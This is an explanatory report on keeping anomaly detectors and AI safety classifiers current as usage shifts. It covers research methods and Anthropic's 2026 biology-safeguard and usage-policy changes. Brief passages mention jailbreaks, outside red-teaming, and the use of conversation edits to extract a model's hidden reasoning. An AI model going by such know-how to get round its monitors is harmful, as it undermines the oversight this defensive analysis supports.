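The most thorough method is full retraining, in which the provider retrains the detector on old and new data together. This preserves what the detector learned from the old data, but it also preserves outdated patterns of use, and a new use can be too rare in the combined data for the detector to learn it. If agent runs make up 10% of this month's sessions and hardly existed in the previous twelve months, they make up less than 1% of the combined data. The provider also has to remove misuse from the new data before retraining, because an anomaly detector treats everything it learns from as normal.

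A sliding window keeps only recent data, such as the last ten weeks. If use changes suddenly and then stays the same, the window's average reflects 90% of the change after nine weeks and all of it after ten. The detector has no record of anything older than ten weeks, including uses that return once a year. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days can't keep ten weeks of sessions, though it could keep weekly averages.

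Exponential forgetting needs only one stored average. If m(t) is the stored average in week t, x(t) is that week's new value, and a is a number between 0 and 1, the update is

m(t+1) = (1 − a)m(t) + a·x(t)

Each weekly update closes a fraction a of the gap between the stored average and the current one, so after n updates the gap is (1 − a)ⁿ of its original size. Suppose the average number of tool calls per session jumps from 20 to 120 and stays there. With a at 0.1, the stored average is 30 after one week and about 61 after five. Covering 90% of the change takes 22 weeks, compared with four weeks when a is 0.5.

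One odd week also distorts the stored average more at the faster setting. If weekly values vary randomly around a stable level, the stored average is as steady as a plain average of (2 − a)/a weeks.

| Method | Weeks to cover 90% of a sudden change | As steady as a plain average of |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, a = 0.1 | 22 | 19 weeks |
| Exponential, a = 0.2 | 11 | 9 weeks |
| Exponential, a = 0.5 | 4 | 3 weeks |
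| Ten-week window | 9 | 10 weeks |

The ten-week window is slightly better than a = 0.2 on both counts, but it requires storing ten values instead of one. Even the slow setting, a = 0.1, loses annual patterns, because all data more than a year old together carry about 0.4% of the weight. No value of a helps a group as small as the pharmacists if the average covers everyone.

Kim, Park and Choo (2024), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, tested exponential forgetting on sensor readings. They subtracted the moving average from the data before the detector scored it. Separately, they kept training the detector's neural network on the readings it classified as normal. The table gives the AUC for each version.

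| Data | No update | Moving average only | Network only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment plant | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.892 |
| Server | 0.674 | 0.749 | 0.689 | 0.764 |
| Spacecraft | 0.645 | 0.799 | 0.640 | 0.801 |

On the spacecraft data, training the network alone lowered the F1 score at the chosen threshold from 0.263 to 0.019. Kim and colleagues think the network had overfitted to the period before the shift. This is a risk when a detector chooses its own training examples, because it leaves out new behaviour that it wrongly classifies as abnormal. They therefore fed all the data into the moving average, which also lets real anomalies into it.

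These results come mostly from data that Kim and colleagues chose for its large shifts. On credit card transactions, which had changed little, the AUC was 0.943 with or without the update. On network traffic from four or more years after the training data, the update raised the AUC from 0.208 to 0.424, a large gain but still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The fourth method, adding selected examples, is simplest when a detector scores each session by its distance from the nearest stored ones, because the provider can then add accepted sessions without training anything. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes safety filters that make this kind of comparison using an AI model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. These filters are probably the closest AI equivalent of a stored reference set. The drawback is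 that every accepted example also makes similar sessions look more normal, so a reviewer's mistake affects more than one session.

Moving only the threshold is the quickest fix, but it doesn't change how sessions rank by suspicion. Suppose ordinary sessions score around 2, misuse around 6 and a new kind of agent run around 8. A threshold of 4 flags nearly all the agent runs. To let most of them through, the provider would have to raise it to about 9 and miss nearly all the misuse. If agent runs scored around 4 and misuse around 8, a threshold of 6 would separate them.

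Even then, the old data may not show where the new threshold belongs. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, a detector's highest score on its training data was 0.225, while the threshold that gave its best result on the test data was 585.845. Finding that threshold required labelled examples from the new period.

### How OWAD chooses what to learn and what to keep

OWAD, the system by Han and colleagues, combines selected examples with limited retraining. It starts with old data that people have accepted as normal and a new batch that nobody has checked.

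First, OWAD calibrates the detector's scores. Raw scores often crowd together, for example between 0.9 and 1.0, which makes old and new data hard to compare. OWAD replaces each score with the share of old normal data that looked less normal, so a score of 0.8 means the item looked more normal than 80% of the old data. Calibration keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't change the detector's accuracy. It does spread the old scores evenly between 0 and 1, which makes any bunching among the new scores easy to see. OWAD then uses a permutation test to check whether the old and new scores differ by more than chance would explain.

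If they do, OWAD looks for a small set of examples that explains the difference. It gives every old and new item a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to balance three aims: reproducing the new distribution of scores with the items it keeps, keeping as many old items and as few new ones as possible, and bringing each weight close to 0 or 1. Preferring old items saves labour because people have already checked them.

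Suppose a provider has 1,000 accepted old sessions, with 200 in each fifth of the calibrated scale. In a new batch of 1,000, 36% fall in the lowest fifth and 16% in each of the others, because 200 of the new sessions are agent runs that the detector scores as unusual. OWAD could match this distribution by keeping all the old sessions and adding 250 new ones from the lowest fifth. That fifth would then hold 450 of 1,250 sessions, or 36%, and each of the others would hold 16%. People would have to check 250 sessions instead of 1,000.

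Reviewers have to check the items in the lowest fifth, because misuse would also land there. OWAD also sends them every new item whose score lies outside the old range, which could be a lot of work if a new use is very different from anything before it.

After people have removed the anomalies, OWAD updates the detector on the old and new items it kept. To protect old knowledge, it adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

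new loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the value of a network parameter before the update, θᵢ* is its value afterwards, and Ωᵢ measures how strongly that parameter affects the detector's output on old data. The larger Ωᵢ is, the larger the penalty for changing the parameter. OWAD calculates Ωᵢ using the weights from the previous step, so old items with low weights have little effect on it. The update can therefore overwrite what the detector learned about habits people have dropped while preserving what it learned about those they still have.

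### What the updates achieved

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic from Kyoto University, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They trained a detector on the earliest data and collected further batches at intervals. Half of each batch was available for updates, and they tested the detector on the other half.

In the log experiment, Han and colleagues updated each method once, using labels for up to 30% of the first new batch. They then tested it on data from the same period and later ones.

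| Method | False positives, first test | False positives, third test | False negatives, first test | False negatives, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 6,585 | 135 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 6,213 | 233 | 28 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 7,369 | 105 | 26 |
| TRANSCENDENT | 1,508 | 3,237 | 552 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 2,519 | 120 | 35 |

OWAD reduced false positives by 38% at the first test and 62% at the third. Ordinary retraining barely helped. UNLEARN, which learns from the detector's individual mistakes, caught more anomalies but raised false positives. TRANSCENDENT, which selects the items that fit the old data worst, had nearly as few false positives as OWAD at the first test but missed more than four times as many anomalies. A provider that measured only complaints from flagged users would have rated OWAD and TRANSCENDENT about equally.

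Han and colleagues' claim that only OWAD reduced both false positives and false negatives holds for the first test but not the later two. In the second, OWAD had the same number of false negatives as with no update. By the third, ordinary retraining had also reduced both kinds of error, though it reduced false positives only slightly. OWAD's false positives rose from 1,491 in the first test to 2,519 in the third, so the benefit of one update didn't last.

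Ordinary retraining performed poorly partly because it used its labels on items close to the detection threshold, which reveal little about the rest of the new distribution. When Han and colleagues applied ordinary retraining to the examples OWAD had chosen, its F-score at the third test rose from 0.40 to 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the full OWAD method. The penalty that protects old parameters added only about 2% to the F-score, perhaps because OWAD also trains on the old items it keeps. For a provider, this suggests that choosing good examples deserves more effort than refining the penalty.

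The label budget affected the rival methods more than OWAD. With few labels, several did worse than with no update, so a small, badly chosen sample can be worse than none. Some overtook OWAD when nearly all the data was labelled. Han and colleagues considered labelling 10% of the data enough for network traffic, 30% for logs and 5% for logins. The absolute numbers, which are more useful for comparison, were 5,000 network records a year and fewer than 1,000 logs for the first update, because many logs were identical.

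Early adaptation worked better than late. Updating OWAD on the first new batch gave an F-score of about 0.65 at the third test, while updating it on the second batch gave less than 0.45. Han and colleagues suggest that the shift had grown by then and become harder to correct. The second batch may also have been less representative of what followed, since these logs were extremely irregular. This is one comparison on one set of logs, which is too little evidence for setting an AI provider's update schedule.

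A trial at a Chinese electricity company showed a larger effect. OWAD updated the detectors in week 9, and Han and colleagues counted false positives in week 18. On one device, the updated detector produced 154 false positives, compared with 1,678 from the original. On another, it produced 98, compared with 3,103. Ordinary changes were the cause. The first device had seen a big change in its number of users and in file transfers, and a system update had changed the order in which services started on the second.

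On a third device, however, false positives rose from 14 in the first week to 79 in week 18, and the test detected no shift. Han and colleagues also couldn't count missed anomalies at the company, because nobody knew how many anomalies there really were. The trial therefore shows that OWAD can reduce a detector's false positives, but not that the detector still catches the anomalies it should.

### Letting the system label its own data

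Mousavipour and colleagues kept OWAD's method of selecting examples but replaced its human labellers with automatic labelling. Their system first trains on labelled normal and attack traffic, and learns to place normal traffic close together. It then scores each new item by comparing it with the average of the normal traffic, and labels it normal or abnormal depending on which group's scores it fits better.

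To prevent forgetting, the system keeps a frozen copy of the old network as a teacher. During the update, the new network has to preserve the teacher's pattern of similarities, so that items that were similar in the old network stay similar. Mousavipour and colleagues chose this over penalties on individual parameters, which they say can make training unstable. Their system's F1 scores were up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's, even though they gave OWAD its best possible threshold.

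Part of this evidence is weak. In the 2019 data for one of the tests, 1,245,236 of the 1,270,155 normal records were synthetic. The researchers generated them because the original data consisted almost entirely of attacks. An update has to learn new legitimate use, and records generated from known examples may be a poor substitute for it. The method also needs labelled attacks at the start, which OWAD does not.

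Automatic labels are riskier for an AI provider than in these tests. If the system misclassifies laboratory automation as weapons research, it will label those sessions abnormal, and training on those labels will reinforce an error that a person might have corrected.

Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, try to limit this risk by learning only from the clearest cases. Their system, RTTAD, scores a new batch and picks the items it classifies most confidently as normal or abnormal. It learns to reconstruct the presumed normal items more accurately and the presumed abnormal ones less accurately. It also pulls the presumed normal items towards their three nearest neighbours among known normal data, then adds them to that pool. It repeats the process until too few clear cases remain.

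The researchers tested RTTAD on 15 public tables, more than half of them medical. To simulate a shift, they grouped each table's normal records into clusters, trained the detector on part of the largest cluster, and left the other clusters for the test.

| Version | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Full RTTAD | 0.841 |
| No update | 0.783 |
| Update without keeping the old normal patterns | 0.659 |

Forgetting reduced performance far more here than in the OWAD experiments. An update that learned only from the new batch did worse than no update on 11 of the 15 tables. On thyroid records, it lowered the AUC from 0.864 to 0.280. But on handwritten digits, the same update raised the AUC from 0.414 to 0.884 and beat the full method.

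RTTAD labeled normal items much more accurately than abnormal ones. Huang and colleagues checked its labels on four tables of data over the first four rounds and found that 74% to 100% of the items labeled normal were normal. On the handwritten digits, only 7% of the items labeled abnormal were abnormal in the first round, and none were in the next three.

For an AI provider, that could be a serious fault. Anomalies made up between 1.2% and 36% of the records in these tables, while misuse might be one session in 10,000. At that rate, the sessions that look most abnormal would be mostly unusual legitimate work, and RTTAD would train the detector to score that work as even more abnormal. A provider could use only the half of the method that learns from presumed normal sessions and have people review the presumed anomalies.

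### Rebuilding only the reference

A detector can fail after a shift for two reasons. The features it measures may no longer separate normal from abnormal, in which case it has to be replaced. Or the features may still work but the reference set is out of date, in which case it only needs new examples. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell how much of the failure comes from the reference set.

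They worked with photographs of industrial objects, where a change of lighting, background or viewpoint can make a sound part look defective. They left each detector unchanged and rebuilt its reference from 16 images of sound parts taken under the new conditions. The share of the loss recovered is

φ = (AUC with new reference − AUC with old reference) / (AUC before the shift − AUC with old reference)

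Cao and colleagues tried this with four image-recognition networks, wherever a change of conditions had lowered AUC by at least five points on a scale of 100. The average losses ranged from 20 to 45 points. The new reference recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss, depending on the network, and at least half of it in 39 of 40 cases. They also gave the original reference 16 extra images, so the gain didn't come merely from having more data.

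They then proved that a new reference can't correct for every shift. It can in principle correct for one that changes every image in the same reversible way, because no information is lost. But if the change varies from image to image in the same direction that distinguishes defects, some of the evidence is lost and no new reference can recover it.

AI traffic probably has both kinds of problem. If a popular coding tool starts adding the same long instructions to every request, a new reference should work well. But if a vaccine researcher and an attacker word their requests similarly, adding more accepted examples won't help a classifier tell them apart.

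Sixteen examples won't always be available, and a handful may differ from the old average by chance. Cao and colleagues' system, also called Renormaly, therefore decides from the data how far to move the reference. In simplified form, the weight on the observed change is

w = max(0, 1 − V/(k·d²))

where k is the number of new examples, V is how much they vary among themselves, and d is the distance between their average and the old one. Suppose V is 200 and d is 10. With one example the weight is 0, with four it is 0.5, and with 16 it is about 0.88. Partial pooling does a similar job with a constant that someone has to choose, as does exponential forgetting.

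Weighting the correction helped most when data were scarce. With a single new image, the weighted correction scored 90.2 and 88.2 on two benchmarks, compared with 88.5 and 86.5 when the system relied fully on the image. With four images, the differences shrank to 0.2 and 0.5 points. The method assumes that someone has verified each new example as normal, which is much harder for AI use in a new profession than for a metal part.

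### What would carry over to AI traffic

These methods for updating anomaly detectors were tested on network records, logs, sensor data, factory images and tables, but none was tested on traffic from AI assistants. The arithmetic of exponential forgetting applies to any measurement, and so does the point that a threshold can't reorder scores. A provider will probably also do better if it keeps accepted old examples when it adds new ones. The percentages may not carry over, because AI sessions are harder to label and misuse is much rarer.

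At the electricity company, an operator took about half an hour to label and explain about 200 log entries for one device, or about nine seconds each. Nobody could judge an agent run with hundreds of tool calls that quickly. At ten minutes a run, 200 runs would take about 33 hours, and some customers' privacy arrangements would prevent staff from opening the sessions at all. A method that needs few labels is therefore even more valuable to an AI provider than to a power company, but with fewer labels, each reviewer's mistake has more influence.

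Because misuse is rare, it is hard to notice when an update makes a detector worse at catching it. If one session in 10,000 is misuse, a random sample of 5,000 contains half a case on average. Even if OWAD's selection made misuse ten times as common in the sample, reviewers would find only about five cases, far too few to show that the detection rate had dropped from 90% to 80%. A provider would have to test each updated detector on a separate collection of confirmed misuse. That would reveal known attacks the detector no longer catches, but not new attacks that resemble the newly accepted use.

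Adding examples of the new use may also not be enough for some detectors. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) studied detectors that judge each item partly by its connections, as fraud detectors do with linked accounts. After the normal data changed, these detectors misclassified familiar normal items as well as new ones. If an AI provider scored accounts by their links to other accounts, a new group of customers could cause false positives among existing customers too.

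### Updating policy classifiers

Researchers have tested updates to policy classifiers on AI prompts, in at least one case on live traffic. These classifiers usually need new training data and retraining whenever a policy or field of use changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system that automates most of this work. It generates new training examples from failures in live traffic, retrains the classifier and redeploys it. This cut the time to adapt to a new threat from days to hours.

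The classifier's mistakes on an unfamiliar threat tended to be of one kind, either blocking too much or missing too much, so the system rebalances the training examples to correct this. Checking for the same imbalance would be useful for a new profession. If nearly all the mistakes on pharmacists' requests are false positives, adding harmless pharmacy examples is a sensible remedy, while adding examples of every kind could leave the imbalance in place.

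Forgetting may be easier to avoid here than in the medical tables. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its classifier usually needed only two update steps to learn a new type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) and remained accurate on familiar prompts. But learning to block a new attack is different from learning to accept legitimate new work that resembles an attack.

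Other systems leave the classifier unchanged. *LiSA* (2026) turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance for a fixed safety filter, because real failures are often too few to justify retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents and updates it mainly by changing a written list of the intentions users may have. A provider could add a line about laboratory automation to that list the day after reviewers accept it, and people could read exactly what had changed.

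A written rule still needs testing, because wording that admits one group may also admit others. *Persona Guardrail* uses one set of examples to propose changes and separate sets to test them. Similar conversations, and those from the same attack, have to stay in the same set. Otherwise, a change could pass because the test contained near-copies of the examples that inspired it. For unlabelled traffic, a stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, which gives them some chance of finding mistakes that both models make.

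## Who may change the definition of normal, and on what evidence

A single line added to make a filter accept laboratory automation can also make it accept weapons research if the line is badly worded. A provider therefore has to decide who may change the reference set and the written rules behind a classifier. It can treat both as controlled documents, giving each version an owner, a date and a recorded reason, and letting staff restore the previous version if the new one works badly.

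The public usage policy, the more detailed rules for a classifier, its training examples, its threshold and the cases it has to pass before release together define normal use for that classifier. These can easily become inconsistent. If staff change the policy but not the training examples, the classifier will keep enforcing the old policy.

Outsiders can follow only some of these changes. Anthropic publishes its usage policy with a history of earlier versions. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version in force since November 12, 2026, is the fifth. Outsiders can see changes to classifiers only when the company describes them, as it did on August 7, 2026, when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards.

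### How Anthropic changed its biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting this to frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere, and the company did not yet have a precise classifier. It estimated that waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

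It is hard to write a precise rule here because legitimate medicine often requires dangerous materials. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against isolating toxins would have blocked that work, but a rule allowing anything with a medical purpose would admit anyone who claimed to have one.

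The pressure for a change was public. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running joke and mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic had also promised in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Its August post doesn't name who formally proposed or approved the update.

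The work took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, which contains the rules for what it should block and allow, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Then they made new training data from the rewritten rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through.

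The experts' comments on the rules matter because they can catch mistakes that tests might miss. Anthropic generates the training examples for its Constitutional Classifiers from the written rules, so the rules in effect supply the labels. If Anthropic used the same method here, a mistake in one rule would have reappeared in every example generated from it. A test generated from the same rules would contain the same mistake and so wouldn't reveal it. An outside expert who knows the work in question might notice the mistake when reading the draft. Anthropic calls its experts diverse but doesn't list their fields, so readers can't easily judge which professions had a say.

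The update mostly reduced the number of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited, as did healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

### What the 85% figure measures

In August, Anthropic reported that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products in testing. In September, it described the same improvement as safeguards that fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure covers all biology-related fallbacks and the second covers only those on harmless elementary requests, so the two reductions could differ greatly.

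Suppose a test produced 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on professional research. If the update removed 85% of the elementary fallbacks and none of the research ones, 320 would remain, a fall of 68%. For the total to fall by 85%, at most 150 could remain, so at least 50 of the research requests would have had to get through. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true if research requests made up very few of the fallbacks in its test, but then the test contained little of the work that biologists complained about.

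The August figure also combines products that handle flagged requests differently. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the API refuses a flagged request unless the customer has turned on a fallback, so a count of fallbacks could miss API refusals, depending on how Anthropic counted. Because products also have different users, nearly all biology flags could disappear from an app popular with students while a drug company using the API noticed hardly any change.

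The biggest omission is how much misuse the classifier misses. A classifier that never flagged anything would reduce fallbacks by 100%, so the 85% reduction is good news only if the classifier still catches what it should. Anthropic says it "generally" does but gives no rate, although the company has published such rates before. For example, its first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

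Anthropic also provided more evidence about detection when it tightened its cybersecurity safeguards in July. It reported how often the new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the change, and had researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test both the old and new safeguards. In September, it loosened the cybersecurity rules for Fable 5.1 and again had outsiders attack the result, this time two organisations and the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The August biology post describes no comparable outside attack. Anthropic may have good reason not to publish exactly which biology requests get through, but it could publish the overall change in detection without helping an attacker much.

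### What a fuller procedure would include

The steps below are mostly recommendations. Anthropic may follow some of them without publishing the fact.

Anyone who finds that the definition is out of date, including support staff and customers, should be able to propose a change. A useful proposal describes the new use, gives real examples, and names the misuse that might get through if the provider accepts the change. For example, if pharmacists use the AI to check prescriptions, someone might pretend to be checking one in order to ask about lethal doses.

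The examples should come from several places, such as sessions that customers agree to share, cases that practitioners write, and artificial cases. Two people should label each one without seeing the other's answer. Their raw agreement can be misleading when nearly everything is harmless. If both call 95% of cases harmless, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

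κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% observed agreement, κ is only about 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The rule is then probably too vague, and the provider should rewrite it before generating thousands of training examples from it.

The person who approves the change should not be the one who wrote it, and neither should choose all the tests. The new version has to pass tests on the newly accepted use, older harmless cases, and confirmed misuse. The comparison on misuse is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the old classifier misses 10 of 500 harmful prompts and the new one misses 20. The 95% confidence intervals for their miss rates are 1.1% to 3.6% for the old classifier and 2.6% to 6.1% for the new one. Because these overlap, a hurried approver might attribute the difference to chance.

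Both classifiers ran on the same prompts, though, so a better test uses only the prompts on which they disagree. If the new one misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time. Staff can also read the 12 prompts. If all 12 exploit the same new exception, staff can narrow it.

Before release, the provider can run the new classifier alongside the old one without acting on the new one's results. Suppose that out of 10 million sessions a day, the old one flags 40,000, and the new one flags 6,000 of those and nothing else. Any misuse that the old classifier catches and the new one misses must be among the other 34,000 sessions, so reviewers can sample those instead of all traffic. If one in 500 of them is misuse, a random sample of 1,000 will contain two cases on average, but has about a 14%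 chance of containing none.

The silent run can't show how attackers will react once the new version is live. A staged release to, say, 1% of traffic helps a little. In the example, flags in that 1% would drop from 400 a day to 60, so the provider would soon notice if the classifier were broken. But with one misuse session in 10,000, that 1% would contain only about ten misuse sessions a day, too few for the provider to quickly notice a modest drop in the detection rate.

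Anthropic has documented releasing a different safeguard in stages. With Fable 5.1, new API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep the record of Claude's earlier thinking, because people copying the model had used such edits to extract that thinking. Existing accounts kept the ability for the time being, to limit disruption, which means that any people copying the model from those accounts kept it too.

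To roll back a change, the provider needs the old classifier, rules and threshold, and it should decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback. Willison recorded that Anthropic reversed its hidden safeguard in June after a public outcry. No published measurement preceded the reversal. A biologist blocked by mistake can try again after a rollback, but the provider can't take back an answer that has helped an attacker, so it's reasonable to require more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it. Even so, a sensible provider would set each emergency restriction to expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so that it doesn't stay in place indefinitely.

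### When the rule changes and behaviour does not

The biology update corrected a classifier that blocked more than Anthropic ultimately wanted. A provider can also change what it wants. Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Spending an evening tormenting Claude for fun did not break this rule on November 11 but did a day later. In the earlier equation, only P(y|x) changed, so comparing old and new traffic could not have detected the change.

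Anthropic intends its rule against sustained, needless abuse of AI models for extreme cases, not for ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research on models. But *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) points out that it is unclear how the company will tell frustration from cruelty. Some users even have a practical reason to be rude. *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar in which ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% on 50 questions with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite. An earlier study by Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite wording often made answers worse, so rudeness may not help. Still, a user who believes it does has a purpose, and a classifier that reacted only to tone would wrongly flag that user.

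Such mistakes do less harm because the usual consequence is mild. On Claude.ai and Claude Code, Anthropic's main response is still to let Claude end the conversation, and the user can start another.

A rule change also affects old data. If Anthropic trained a classifier on conversations that reviewers had accepted in October, the classifier could learn that cruelty to models is fine. Each stored label should therefore include the policy version the reviewer applied. After a rule change, staff can then find the affected examples and review only those again.

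The same policy also loosened some rules. According to Rijo, it dropped a blanket ban on targeting voters with messages based on their personal profiles. A classifier trained on the previous policy might therefore have been right to block a campaign consultant's request for such messages on November 11 but wrong to block it on November 12, provided the request broke no other rule.

Other changes are harder to classify. Rijo presents the ban on planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems as new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the surrounding section on deceptive campaigns as a consolidation of rules scattered across the old policy. The difference affects how older labels in the reference set are handled. If the old policy already prohibited a network of fake review sites, a reviewer who accepted one in 2025 made a mistake, and the label needs correcting.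 Otherwise, the reviewer was right at the time, and the label only needs a date.

Changes in behaviour lead to changes in rules, but someone has to decide to make them. Anthropic revises the policy about once a year in response to new capabilities and customer feedback, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists what the company learns about how people use its models as a reason for revision. The 2026 revision includes examples for Claude's longer, more independent work and draws on misuse seen over the previous year. Users had 35 days' notice before it took effect. A yearly schedule is reasonable for public rules, which people need time to read, but it is too slow for a classifier's examples. Fable's biology classifier needed a major correction within two months of launch.

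Providers sometimes report rule changes and better accuracy as one improvement. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before, and elsewhere in the same post that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. This is partly because the company now lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose 100 earlier flags consisted of 40 vulnerability searches, 40 plain mistakes and 20 attempts to develop exploits. If the new rule removes all the vulnerability searches and a better classifier removes half the mistakes, flags fall by 60%, but two thirds of that fall comes from the new rule. Users benefit from both changes, but anyone who wants to know whether the classifier has improved should apply the new rule to the old flags before comparing.

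Labels also depend on how sure the company was of a violation when it acted. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation. It can now act if it suspects one, although its possible responses now also include warnings and limits. It also states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A suspended account is therefore weaker evidence of misuse than it was, and a blocked request is weaker still. If a provider stored either one as confirmed misuse, a classifier trained on those records would repeat the previous classifier's mistakes.

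The correct label can depend on the customer's contract. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its restrictions for some government customers, so the same request could be acceptable from one agency and prohibited for everyone else. Sessions allowed only under such an exception should stay out of the general reference set, because including them would make prohibited use look normal.

### Testing whether a definition is current

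The usual way to test a classifier is to train it on a random part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. When use is changing, this understates the errors, because the training data already includes examples of the new uses in the test. A time-ordered test avoids this problem by training only on data from before a chosen date and testing only on later data. Han and colleagues tested OWAD this way.

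As an invented example, suppose that agent runs start to spread in July. A classifier trained and tested on a random split of sessions from January to September might show a false positive rate of 0.5%. One trained only on sessions from January to June might show 0.6% in July, 0.8% in August and 1.1% in September. These monthly rates are what customers would have experienced if the provider had kept using June's classifier. If the provider tolerates at most 0.8%, it should update the classifier about every two months. It should repeat the test with several starting dates, since a single one may fall just before an unusual change.

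Hindsight can leak into such a test. If investigators discovered in August that an account active in May was fraudulent, that account should still count as normal in the June training data, because the provider did not know about the fraud in June. The test sessions, however, should have the best labels available now, assigned under the rules in force when the sessions took place.

The harmless test cases need updating too. HaloGuard's false positive rate in English was about five times as high on one test set as on another, so a provider can greatly change the rate it reports by choosing a different set. Developers who run the same cases before every release will also end up tuning the classifier to those cases. A reasonable compromise is to keep some cases fixed for comparison over the years, replace others with recent uses every month or two, and hide the rest from the developers. When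 a rule changes, someone has to check whether the old cases are still harmless under the new one.

Results should come with a range for each segment. The following figures are invented, and every session in them is legitimate.

| Segment | Sessions checked | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers writing in English | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| Users writing in Hindi | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
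| Pharmacists | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |

Pharmacists have the best rate in the table, but it is based on the least evidence, so their true rate could be twelve times the programmers' rate. The Hindi result is already good evidence of a problem, even though it comes from only eight flags.

These ranges assume that the sessions are independent, but sessions from one account tend to resemble each other. If each account contributes m sessions and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same account, the effective sample size is

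n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 400 Hindi sessions came from ten accounts with 40 sessions each, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 82 independent sessions. The range would be much wider, and the evidence of a problem much weaker. The provider would learn more by checking a few sessions from each of a hundred accounts.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

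Banks have had formal guidance on this for longer than AI companies. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have informed people who hadn't built a model challenge it, to monitor models in use, and to run a time-ordered test, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period the developers hadn't used. The guidance addressed banks, so it is only an example for AI providers.

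The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends monitoring AI systems after release, giving users ways to report problems and appeal, and planning for incidents, recovery and changes to the system. It doesn't set an acceptable false positive rate or a schedule for updates. A company could follow the framework without publishing anything about misuse it failed to detect.

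The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit, it requires suitable and representative data and monitoring after sale. A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot doesn't obviously belong in that class, but the data requirements are still a good standard for a reference set, particularly that data represent the people affected.

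European privacy law affects the reference set more directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for storing personal data, can't freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose, and may keep it only as long as the original purpose requires. A provider therefore can't simply keep every accepted conversation forever in case it is useful for a later comparison. People can also ask for deletion in many circumstances. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, which might include closing an account that a person needs for work.

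### What a provider can keep as evidence

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for its most capable models is partly meant to help legitimate users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists reducing false positives among the rule's stated purposes, along with catching new attacks, and notes that Anthropic keeps some data for longer.

Under a 30-day retention limit, a provider can still test whether June's classifier works in September, because it has the old classifier and September's sessions. Checking that September's classifier still accepts what people legitimately did in June is harder, because the provider may have deleted the June sessions it needs. It can keep June's daily totals and scores, but it can't run a new classifier on them.

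Before deleting the June sessions, staff could write a general description of each accepted use and later generate artificial examples from it to replace the sessions, without using any customer's words. These examples would cover only the uses that staff had noticed and described, and they would lack the odd formatting and mixed languages that cause many false positives.

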